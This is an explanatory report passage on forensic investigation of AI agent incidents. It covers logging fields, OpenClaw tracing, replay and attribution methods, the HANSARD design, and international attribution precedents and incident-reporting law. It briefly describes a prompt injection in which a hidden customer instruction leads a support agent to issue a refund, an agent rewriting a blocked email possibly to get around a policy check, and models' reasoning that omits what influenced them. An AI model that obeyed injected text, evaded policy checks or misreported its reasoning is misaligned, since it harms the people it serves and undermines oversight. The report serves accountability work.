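A log that records every event and has never been altered can still be useless in a dispute if it omits the disputed fact. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that one missing field can make a whole class of rules impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, if a rule says that a person must approve every deletion and the log has no field for approvals, no one can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. Zhao and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically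 but doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

| Field | What to record | What it can help settle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the versions of its tools | Whether investigators are testing the system that caused the harm |
| Instructions | The operator's standing instructions and the user's request | Whether anyone asked for the action |
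| Inputs | Documents, web pages and tool replies that the model read | Whether false or malicious text misled it |
| Tool calls | Every command and its result, including failed and blocked attempts | What the agent did, and what it tried to do |
| Permissions | What the agent could do at that moment, and who allowed it | Whether someone had given it too much access |
| Human approvals | Who approved, what they saw and how long they took | Whether a person made a real decision |
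| Time | A clock reading and a sequence number | The order of events, and whether outside records agree |

The log should record exact values. An entry such as "The agent queried the database" is of little use without the query and the data that came back. The log should also record failed attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, so the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval to send it. A log of only successful actions would show an ordinary email, and nobody could tell whether the agent had corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

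When agents delegate work to one another, each log should also identify who made the request. Otherwise, the only log that implicates anyone may be that of the agent that carried out a harmful command. In Agent Flight Recorder, each delegated task includes the hash of the log entry in which the delegating agent requested it. An investigator can follow these hashes from one company's log to another's.

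Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for decisions by an agent's safety rules, every result from a search by field was relevant, compared with about 1% of the results from a plain text search.

### Tracing an action in OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free personal assistant that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can send emails, change files and run commands. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) installed it on a test machine and performed one action at a time, copying the disk after each. They then compared the copies to see which files had changed.

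The most useful file is the session transcript, which contains the user's messages, the model's replies, and each tool call with its result. If OpenClaw deleted a folder of photographs at 3 am and its owner denied asking for this, an investigator would find the deletion in the transcript and trace it back to one of three origins.

A log can include the user's request. A Telegram message, for example, includes the sender's name and account number, and the time. If the message reads "delete the photographs", the owner's denial of having asked for the deletion is false, unless someone else was using the account. If it reads "free up some space", the agent chose how to carry out a vague request. Gruber and Hilgert put such cases in a separate category, between a direct instruction and the agent's own initiative.

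OpenClaw keeps a list of scheduled tasks and a history of when each one ran. A task that ran at 3 am would explain why no message came just before the deletion. The investigator would then have to find out who created the task, since the agent can schedule tasks itself while carrying out an earlier request.

The main agent can start helper agents and give them tasks. A helper's transcript labels the main agent's instructions "user", so an investigator who read only that transcript could blame the owner for an instruction that the main agent wrote. The main agent's transcript shows where the instruction came from.

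OpenClaw also writes a separate running log. If a tool call appears there but not in the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. When OpenClaw starts up, it deletes running logs more than 24 hours old, so someone who restarts it to see what went wrong may destroy the best check on the transcript. Deleted conversations last longer because OpenClaw only renames their files.

Even a genuine transcript doesn't prove what the owner knew, because with some models OpenClaw shows the user only the final reply and keeps the tool calls in the transcript file. OpenClaw also doesn't save everything the model read before each decision, so investigators have to reconstruct part of it from files that may have changed since. Gruber and Hilgert examined one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the software is changing quickly, so file locations and deletion rules may already be different.

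### Why a replay may differ

Engineers often investigate a suspected fault in ordinary software by running it again with the same input, but an AI agent may behave differently the second time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties. They say behavior varies because the model generates text partly at random, the notes and files it reads change between runs, and outside services return different answers.

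Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model on a provider's servers can vary between runs even with deliberate randomness turned off, because the servers group requests differently, which causes small rounding differences. Investigators may get more consistent results from a model on their own computer, which Shah found could repeat a run exactly if it started from the same random seed.

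Even a saved copy of the system may be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of an AI model, so only the environment could vary. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run for 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and for 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies of each state agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The copies differed from the original because the researchers had not saved the random number generator's position in its sequence. When they saved that too, every copy matched the original.

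The differences never changed the final score in that experiment, so an imperfect replay may still give the right answer. But investigators should first replay an incident without changing anything and check that the result matches what happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no replay method with a reported measure of how closely its replays matched the original run.

One replay proves little, so Shah's method runs many from different steps and compares how often the harm occurs. In his example, a customer hides an instruction to issue a full refund in a message to a support agent. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent issues the refund in 40% of replays that start before the lookup, 40% that start just before the decision, and 100% that start just after it. The decision is the last step where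 a retry could have prevented the refund, so Shah's method identifies it as the cause. Someone reading the log might have blamed the later step that issued the refund.

Shah tested the method only on small artificial models in which he already knew the cause. The method also needs simulated tools, because an investigator can't send a real refund a hundred times.

### The model's own explanation

An agent's explanation of why it acted may be unreliable, whether investigators ask for it afterward or read the reasoning it wrote at the time. OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider sends. For leading models this is often only a summary, sometimes with an encrypted version that the investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from one Google model detailed and useful, but they cite research by AI companies and others showing that models often omit what influenced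 their answers.

An explanation written after the event is even weaker evidence, because the model may produce a plausible story from the same log the investigator is reading. If an agent explains that it deleted a database because "the user wanted a clean start", the investigator should look for a message in which the user asked for one. Written reasoning is more useful as a lead than as proof. If it mentions a supplier who isn't in the user's request, the investigator can search for that name in the documents the agent read.

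HANSARD keeps an agent's explanation as evidence that the agent wrote those words, but never uses it to establish a cause. Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the reasoning, partly because it may contain private information and some providers may forbid customers to log it. This loses some useful leads, so keeping the reasoning as a separate, clearly labelled record seems better where the provider allows it.

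### What each level of access allows

How much investigators can establish depends on which parts of the system they can examine. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access and illustrates them with an invented financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction.

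| Access | Evidence available | Who has it in the example | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internal values and training data, along with its logs | The AI provider | Tampered training examples caused the bad advice | High |
| Grey-box | Logs, instructions, reference documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals | The advice firm | A suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and the transaction checks ran as configured | Medium |
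| Black-box | Only what goes in and what comes out | An outside regulator | The assistant steered customers consistently, but the cause could be the model or its inputs | Low |

The confidence ratings do not account for who has a reason to lie. The provider has the best evidence and is also a suspect. Its finding is believable here because the provider blamed its own training data. If it had blamed the firm's documents, the regulator would have had good reason to ask for the same access the provider had before accepting the result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard for others to repeat, so even a white-box finding is not automatically conclusive.

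If a provider updates its model before a regulator investigates, the regulator cannot be sure it is testing the version that gave the advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, time-stamped record that links each output to the exact model, settings and documents behind it. A provider could create this record by signing a hash of these details for each answer, but the regulator would still need access to the old model to test it.

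Different kinds of evidence last very different lengths of time. The processor's working memory may be gone within a second, and the full text that the model read usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it. Reference documents change from week to week. The model and its training data last longest, but they usually stay with the provider. Investigators should therefore first copy the evidence that will disappear soonest, even if other evidence looks more important. The people harmed can rarely do this themselves, so they depend on what the operator set up before the incident.

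### HANSARD's plan for groups of agents

HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues published in August 2026, combines many of these ideas for systems in which several agents work together. Before the agents start, their operator publishes a sealed statement of what it will record, which channels it will not record, and how long it will keep the data. If a record is missing after an incident, investigators can tell whether the operator had promised to keep it.

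HANSARD describes recorders, called witnesses, that sit outside the agents and make an entry whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, sends a message to another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. Each witness numbers its entries, links them in a hash chain and regularly publishes the latest hash. If several companies are involved, each publishes hashes of its own log but reveals the contents only in legal proceedings. A company could then prove that a log entry is authentic without publishing the model behind it.

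After an incident, investigators replay the run many times with the recorded tool replies, leaving out one agent at a time. This works well if one agent was decisive. If the agents are interchangeable, another simply takes over the missing agent's work and the harm still happens. Each agent then looks innocent, and so does each company that supplied one. Sardianos and colleagues fear that someone could arrange this on purpose, and propose a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho), that would reveal it:

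ρ = (v(A) − Σv({a})) / v(A)

Here v is the drop in the probability of harm. For v(A), investigators leave out all the agents, and for v({a}) they leave out only agent a. Σ means they add up the drops for the individual agents.

Suppose three interchangeable agents can access a company's bank account, and one makes a fraudulent payment. The payment happens in every replay with all three agents and never happens when all three are left out, so v(A) = 1. Leaving out any one agent lowers the probability only from 100% to 95%, so v({a}) = 0.05 for each agent.

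ρ = (1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05)) / 1 = 0.85

A value near 1 means that the harm depended on the group and that removing a single agent would hardly have helped. Other arrangements give very different values:

| Arrangement | v(A) | v({a}) for each agent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three can make the payment | 1 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Only one of them can make it | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| All three must take part | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | −2 |

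A high ρ doesn't clear the agent that made the payment. HANSARD also lets investigators replay the incident with the other agents' actions fixed as they were. If agents 2 and 3 did nothing originally, they do nothing in the replay. Leaving out agent 1 then prevents the payment, which identifies agent 1 as a cause. If investigators find no agent whose removal prevents the payment, they report only that they found none within the limits of their search.

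A high ρ doesn't reveal anyone's intentions either. Engineers often run interchangeable agents so that a service keeps working when one fails, and such a system would score just as high as one designed to hide responsibility.

HANSARD also limits what investigators may claim from each kind of evidence. From an ordinary log, they may only suggest explanations. They may describe what happened if they have a sealed and complete log from one witness, and name a cause if replays succeed. They may name a responsible person or organisation only if independent witnesses from separate organisations support the finding. By that standard, Anthropic's own records of the 2025 spying campaign could not have justified naming China, however complete they were.

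These limits are sensible, but HANSARD is only a design and has no field results. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established what value of ρ should cause concern, or how it behaves when only some agents are interchangeable. The estimates would also be imprecise. If leaving out an agent prevented the harm in 5 of 100 replays, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. A valid replay may be impossible with commercial models that providers change without notice, and investigators should not claim to have found a cause if so. The witnesses also miss anything that travels through a channel they don't cover, and nobody knows what resources they would need in a busy system.

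A useful trial would give several companies' agents a shared task and cause failures whose origin only the organisers know. Investigators would then try to trace the failures using HANSARD's records. How often they blamed the wrong agent would matter as much as how often they found the cause.

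## Investigators who can demand evidence and judge it

An unaltered log doesn't help the people harmed if its owner refuses to show it to them. The UN mission on Minab, for example, had to reach its finding without the American records. How much a third party can achieve depends on who appoints it, what evidence it can compel, what standard of proof it applies and what happens after it names a culprit.

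Courts and technical bodies have mostly investigated weapons with little autonomy. The exception is the naval mine, which explodes when a ship triggers it, without anyone deciding to attack that ship.

### A missile and a mine in the Persian Gulf

On 16 October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. In April 1988, the US warship Samuel B. Roberts struck a mine that injured ten sailors, and American forces attacked two more groups of platforms. The United States called both operations self-defence.

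Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1992. The judges could hear the case only because a 1955 treaty between the two countries protected freedom of commerce, according to the court's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003). In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the court rejected the American claim of self-defence, partly because the evidence against Iran was too weak.

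The United States had to prove that Iran had fired the missile. Iran suggested that Iraq had done it, but the judges did not have to choose between the two countries, so their ruling doesn't mean that Iraq was guilty. They found a problem with each piece of American evidence:

| Evidence about the missile | Problem |
|---|---|
| Fragments from other attacks in 1987, which pointed to a Chinese-made Silkworm missile | Nobody had recovered fragments of the missile that hit this ship |
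| Satellite and aerial pictures of alleged Iranian launch sites | They were too unclear, even with experts to explain them |
| A Kuwaiti officer who saw a missile pass overhead | He testified ten years later and saw neither the launch nor the impact; the Arabic version of his statement gave no direction of flight |
| Shipping and defence publications that blamed Iran | The judges could not tell what these reports were based on |
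| A threat by Iran's president three months earlier | It did not show who carried out any later attack |

On the publications, the Court repeated a warning from an earlier case that many reports may come from one source, and are then worth no more as evidence than that source. Anyone who counts two database entries on the Minab strike as independent confirmation ignores this warning.

The evidence about the mine was better. Searchers found other mines nearby with serial numbers matching those of mines on the Iran Ajr, an Iranian vessel that American forces had boarded in 1987. The Court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", noting that both Iran and Iraq were laying mines at the time.

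A civil court might well have accepted the evidence of the matching mines. Suppose the judges had started with even odds, and such mines were five times as likely to turn up nearby if Iran had laid the one that exploded than if it had not. The probability that Iran was responsible would have risen to about 83%. The Court evidently wanted stronger evidence but never said how strong, and one of its judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised it for this in a separate opinion. A high standard makes sense when a state is trying to justify an attack, but governments need to know what the standard is before they collect the evidence.

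Another part of the judgment matters more for autonomous weapons. Even assuming that Iran was behind the other incidents too, the judges did not find an "armed attack" on the United States. They reasoned that a Silkworm fired from more than 100 km away could not have been aimed at the Sea Isle City in particular, only programmed to hit some target in Kuwaiti waters. They also held that no one had proved Iran laid its mines specifically to harm American ships.

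A state that sends autonomous drones into a busy shipping lane could argue in the same way that it never chose whose ships they would hit. It might still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but a country whose ship was hit would find it harder to show that it had a right to strike back.

The Court also rejected Iran's claim, because the attacks had not interrupted any oil trade between Iran and the United States, and it dismissed an American counter-claim.

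The same court had been more lenient with an accuser in 1949. Mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel had damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors. Albania controlled the coast and most of the evidence, so the judges let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. They held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid the minefield without its knowledge, although they never established who had laid it.

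This reasoning could help the victims of an autonomous weapon when only the accused state has the logs. But the International Court of Justice can ask a state for documents and can't force it to produce them. Britain itself withheld naval orders in the Corfu case, and the judges did not hold the refusal against it.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

A fact-finding mission from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, determined whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria but had no authority to say who had used them. In August 2015 the UN Security Council, including Syria's ally Russia, voted unanimously to create a Joint Investigative Mechanism of the OPCW and the UN to identify those responsible.

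By October 2017 the mechanism had blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and one with the nerve agent sarin, and the Islamic State group for two with mustard agent. It named nobody in five of the first nine cases it examined. Investigators are easier to believe when they have blamed both sides and admit when they don't know.

The sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. Impurities in the sarin matched Syria's stockpile, and the crater looked like one left by a bomb dropped from an aircraft. The match alone would have shown only who made the sarin, much as serial numbers at Abqaiq showed who made the missiles. The crater and reports of Syrian aircraft nearby helped show who delivered the sarin.

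Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town, having judged it too dangerous, and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft allegedly flew. These were real weaknesses, because other people had collected the samples and the chain of custody was incomplete. But samples that the Syrian government supplied also contained traces of sarin, so Syria could hardly say that its opponents had planted all of them.

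On 24 October 2017, two days before the mechanism delivered its report on Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed an extension of its mandate. Russia vetoed two more attempts in November, and the mechanism closed. Earlier that year, Russia and China had also vetoed sanctions based on the mechanism's first findings.

The OPCW's members then got around the veto by voting in June 2018, 82 to 24, to let the organisation's own staff identify attackers. The new Investigation and Identification Team uses the standard "reasonable grounds to believe". In its first four reports, up to February 2024, it blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in three places and the Islamic State group for one elsewhere. Syria refused to let the team in, although the treaty obliges members to cooperate. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote in the organisation, which was a mild penalty but went further than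 the Security Council had.

The first mechanism ended and the second survived because of voting rules, not the quality of the investigators. One state could block the first, while the second needed only a majority.

The methods used to investigate chemical attacks would only partly work for autonomous weapons. Sarin carries impurities from the process that made it, and laboratories in several countries can test the same sample. A drone's software can be lost with the drone or changed in the next update, and outsiders seldom have a reference copy.

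### Several verdicts on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government, and killed all 298 people on board. The weapon was a Buk, a crew-operated air defence system. Several bodies investigated, each to answer a different question.

The Dutch Safety Board reported in 2015 that a Buk warhead had exploded beside the cockpit of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. It named no culprit, because air accident investigators are supposed to prevent accidents rather than assign guilt. Police and prosecutors from the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine separately looked for suspects. They used intercepted calls, and photographs and videos of the missile launcher on the road, to trace it to a Russian army brigade based in Kursk.

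In *Stateless Attribution*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017) credit Bellingcat's open-source investigators with making the official findings more precise. They also argue that the official team's international make-up and the published technical details persuaded most outsiders, even though Russia denied everything.

In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian of murder for their part in obtaining and using the launcher, and sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment. It acquitted a fourth man for lack of evidence about his role. The acquittal makes the convictions more credible, because the judges did not treat membership of the group as proof of guilt. Nobody has established in court who gave the order to fire. In 2023 the prosecutors said they had strong indications that President Vladimir Putin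 had approved supplying the system, but not enough evidence to prosecute.

Australia and the Netherlands also accused the Russian state before the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. On 12 May 2025 the council ruled that their claims were well founded and that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between governments. Russia, which had walked out of the proceedings in 2024, appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025.

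The council consists of representatives of 36 governments, so Russia could call the council's decision political. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judges are independent of governments, also held Russia responsible in July 2025. It did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired, because Russia was responsible for the actions of both. All of these verdicts relied heavily on the evidence the prosecutors had collected, so they corroborate one another less than verdicts based on separate investigations would.

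| Body | Who appoints it | What it can compel | Standard of proof | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect the judges | It can request documents but not force a state to hand them over | Not stated in *Oil Platforms* | A binding judgment, which the Security Council may enforce |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism | The UN Secretary-General chose its leaders | A UN resolution obliged Syria to cooperate, with no practical way to force it | Its own scale, from "sufficient" to "overwhelming" evidence | A report to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto |
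| OPCW identification team | The OPCW's director-general | Treaty members must cooperate, but Syria refused | Reasonable grounds to believe | Members can suspend a state's vote |
| Dutch criminal court | The Dutch state | Witnesses and records at home; elsewhere it depends on other states | Proof for a criminal conviction | Prison sentences, if police can arrest the convicted |
| ICAO council | Member states elect 36 governments | Little, if the accused state walks out | Whether the claim is well founded in fact and law | A decision on reparations, subject to appeal |

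Only the criminal court could send officers to seize evidence, and its power ended at the Dutch border.

### RAND's plan for a cyber consortium without governments

No international body has the job of naming those responsible for cyberattacks. In 2017 Davis and colleagues proposed one, the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. It would have 20 to 40 members from technology companies, universities and research groups, and no government representatives.

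They gave three reasons for leaving governments out: officials often withhold their evidence, have political motives for accusing rivals, and might steer investigators away from their own spying. The Internet Governance Project (2017), a group of academics who study internet governance, compared this with the argument for keeping that governance independent of states. According to CyberScoop's *International nonprofit would ease work of cyber-attribution*, Microsoft paid for the study, although the company had earlier called for an intergovernmental body.

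A case would go through these steps:

1. The victim of an attack asks for an investigation and offers access to its network.
2. The consortium decides whether to accept. Davis and colleagues suggest a rule like that of the US Supreme Court, where four of the nine judges are enough to take a case.
3. A team of usually fewer than ten people studies the evidence. Members first work separately, which protects their companies' methods, and then look for agreement. Other members try to find fault with the result.
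4. The consortium shows its findings to the parties concerned and gives them time to respond.
5. It publishes the evidence, the name of the suspected attacker and its level of confidence, with minority opinions if members disagree.

The consortium would not recommend punishments. It would be permanent, because attackers reuse servers and code, and a team that remembers earlier cases can recognise them. It would also settle on one name for each group of attackers. Microsoft used to call one Russian group Strontium, while CrowdStrike called it Fancy Bear and FireEye called it APT28. Such differences make it hard for outsiders to see when companies agree.

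Davis and colleagues admit that some attacks can't be attributed without secret intelligence, and they want the consortium to say so when this happens. After the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, Kaspersky proved from the malware alone that someone had forged the link to North Korea, and a consortium could have checked and published that within weeks. But American investigators needed legal powers and help from several governments to name two Russian officers as the malware's developers. A consortium would therefore probably be better at clearing a wrongly accused suspect than at identifying the attacker.

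Only victims could ask the consortium for an investigation, so a government or company that believed it had been falsely accused would have to rely on the victim to request one. The consortium would be much more useful against false accusations if the accused could also apply, on condition that they open their own records.

The consortium could not compel anyone to hand over evidence. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China in 2025, a victim might have supplied its login records, but the records of what Claude did belonged to Anthropic. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators still have no standard procedure for getting evidence from an AI provider.

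Trust would also be hard to build. Davis and colleagues mention accusations that Kaspersky ignored suspected Russian attacks and that FireEye received money from the CIA's investment fund. Their list of possible members includes Kaspersky, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the Chinese company Huawei. A mixture of nationalities should make it harder for one government to control the result, but members could also split along national lines, with the Chinese members dissenting from reports in which the American members blame China.

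They also did not settle who would fund the consortium, though they suggest charities at first, or technology and telecommunications companies. A consortium that depended on Microsoft's money would have to decide what to say when an attacker got in through a flaw in Windows. The plan has remained a proposal.

### Sealed records of every attack

The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wanted states to collect the evidence themselves, before anyone accused them. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a May 2013 working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, they assumed a treaty that banned most autonomous weapons but allowed remotely operated ones.

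Like Kallenborn 12 years later, Gubrud and Altmann doubted that inspectors could enforce such a ban by examining the weapons' software. They instead proposed that states record each attack and be able to prove later that a person had ordered it.

Suppose an operator uses an armed drone to attack a lorry:

1. The control console records what the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The operator and the commander each identify themselves with a code, perhaps stored on a physical key.
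2. The operator gives the order to fire at 10:14:05. A sealed device on the console calculates a cryptographic hash of the last part of the recording and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", because everyone would know how it works.
3. A second glass box on the drone notes that the missile left at 10:14:06 and stores the identifier sent by the console.
4. The state keeps the recording. Inspectors from a treaty organisation later collect the hashes and times, and check that nobody has tampered with the boxes.
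5. If someone presents good evidence that the drone acted by itself, the organisation asks for the recording. The state produces it, and the inspectors check it against the hash.

If the drone's box showed a launch at 10:14:04, a second before the order, the order could not have caused the launch. This comparison works only if the clocks agree to within a fraction of a second.

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the recording since the attack. This would rule out the kind of suspicion raised by the drone controller Russia handed to the Americans after the alleged attack on Putin's residence, since someone could have altered the controller at any time before the handover. To cheat, a state would have to fake the video of the operator while each attack was happening.

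The hash can't show whether the operator thought about the decision, because someone who approves everything the software suggests also produces a valid order. The recording would reveal more, because it might show that the lorry was on the screen for only two seconds. Gubrud and Altmann also want the commander to judge the target without relying on automatic recognition. Armies that choose targets with systems like Maven do rely on it, so many of their records would show a breach of the proposed rule even if a person had pressed the button.

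They concede that proving which person gave the order is difficult, since officers can lend one another their keys.

The easiest way for a state to cheat would be to use an unregistered weapon with no glass box. Russia's Molniya drones are cheap enough for an army to build some outside the official system. The treaty organisation would then find no hash matching the attack, and the state could say that someone else had carried it out. Investigators would need wreckage, radar tracks or other evidence to link the drone to its owner, so the scheme can help settle who made the decision only after they have established who sent the weapon.

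Drones that explode on impact cause another problem because they destroy the glass box on board. The console's box would still show that someone gave an order, but inspectors could no longer compare the two times or confirm that the drone had received the order. The scheme therefore works best for drones that fire a missile and come home, unlike the Kargu-2 and the Molniya, which have caused most of the argument.

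The recording also starts too late to explain some mistakes. It covers the period just before the order, but the error behind the Minab strike was apparently in a database entry that was years old, so even a perfect record of that morning might show a careful officer approving what looked like a naval building.

A state might also say that it had lost the recording. Gubrud and Altmann don't say what should happen then, and without a rule, states would have an incentive to get rid of embarrassing recordings. The treaty could presume that the weapon acted autonomously unless the state produced a matching record. That would be harsh on an army whose records were destroyed when its headquarters was bombed, so the rule would need an exception for losses the state could prove.

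An enemy who stole the organisation's database could learn how many attacks each console had ordered, and when, from the times stored beside the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes themselves. To hide this information, the state could include the time in the hashed data and submit only the hash. The organisation's own receipt would show roughly when the hash arrived.

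Showing investigators a recording would reveal far more, including how clearly the drone's camera sees at night and who operated it. Gubrud and Altmann want the state to reveal only selected details to the inquiry. But a single hash can be checked only against the whole recording, so it would no longer match if the state blurred the operator's face. The glass box would have to calculate separate hashes for the video, the commands and the identities, so that the state could reveal one part without the others.

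Gubrud and Altmann's shorter statement of the idea, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds routine inspections of bases and factories and relies on national intelligence services to notice any large secret programme. These measures would help detect unregistered weapons, though a workshop that assembles small drones is much harder to spot than a missile factory.

The scheme would be most valuable to a state that was telling the truth. If the Libyan government's forces had kept such recordings in 2020, they could have shown an operator ordering each Kargu-2 attack. At present, outsiders learn little when an army refuses to release records, because innocent armies also protect their secrets. If an innocent army could clear itself by opening one small part of a sealed file, refusing would look much more suspicious.

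### What the UN talks had agreed by the end of 2026

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced anything close to such a system. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 doesn't require weapons to keep logs or give outside investigators a role. It requires "internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, which leaves the inquiry to the military that used the weapon and allows it to withhold its findings. The Pentagon was still withholding its findings on Minab in late November 2026.

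The final report, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, doesn't seem to have gone further. The following week, the group's chair listed "measures related to responsibility and accountability" among the results but mentioned neither shared records nor outside investigators, according to a machine-generated transcript of the meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*). Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before adoption.

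Turkey, where the Kargu-2 is made, stated its interpretation of the report a few hours before the group adopted it by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and don't require anyone to share source code or training data. The Gubrud–Altmann plan would require neither, because inspectors would check records of attacks, not the weapon's software. But Turkey also opposes using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty, so meeting its objection about source code would not win its support.

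In November, states gave the group a new mandate. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The consensus requirement gives every member a veto, like the one Russia had in the Security Council over Syria, so any state that expects to be investigated can block the creation of an investigator.

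### Legal duties to log and report

Civilian AI is subject to stricter rules, at least on paper. The EU's AI Act requires both the providers of high-risk systems and the organisations that use them to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Six months may be too short for someone who sues years later, as the plaintiffs in the Tesla case did.

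A provider must also report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the cause.

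The regulator can demand more evidence than most of the international bodies can. It can require documents and training data and, if other methods have failed, the source code. This would give it nearly the same access as the provider.

The process is weakest at the start, because the provider doesn't have to report until it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A company that sincerely believes an incident was "user error, not AI", as Amazon said of its outage, may conclude that it has nothing to report. The act also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, which should make that conclusion harder to defend. Organisations using a system must report serious incidents to the provider, so the provider is not always the only one who knows about them.

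These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. Since August 2025, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office.

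The act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes it. It would not require a European army to keep logs when using a targeting system like Maven. If the police used the same software to pick suspects, the civilian rules would apply.

Some US states have passed laws requiring the developers of the most advanced models to report incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

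The California law defines these incidents narrowly. They include injuries or deaths caused by a developer losing control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An AI agent that deleted part of a cloud service would normally fall outside the definition. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so people harmed in an incident could not use that law to find out what the developer told the state.
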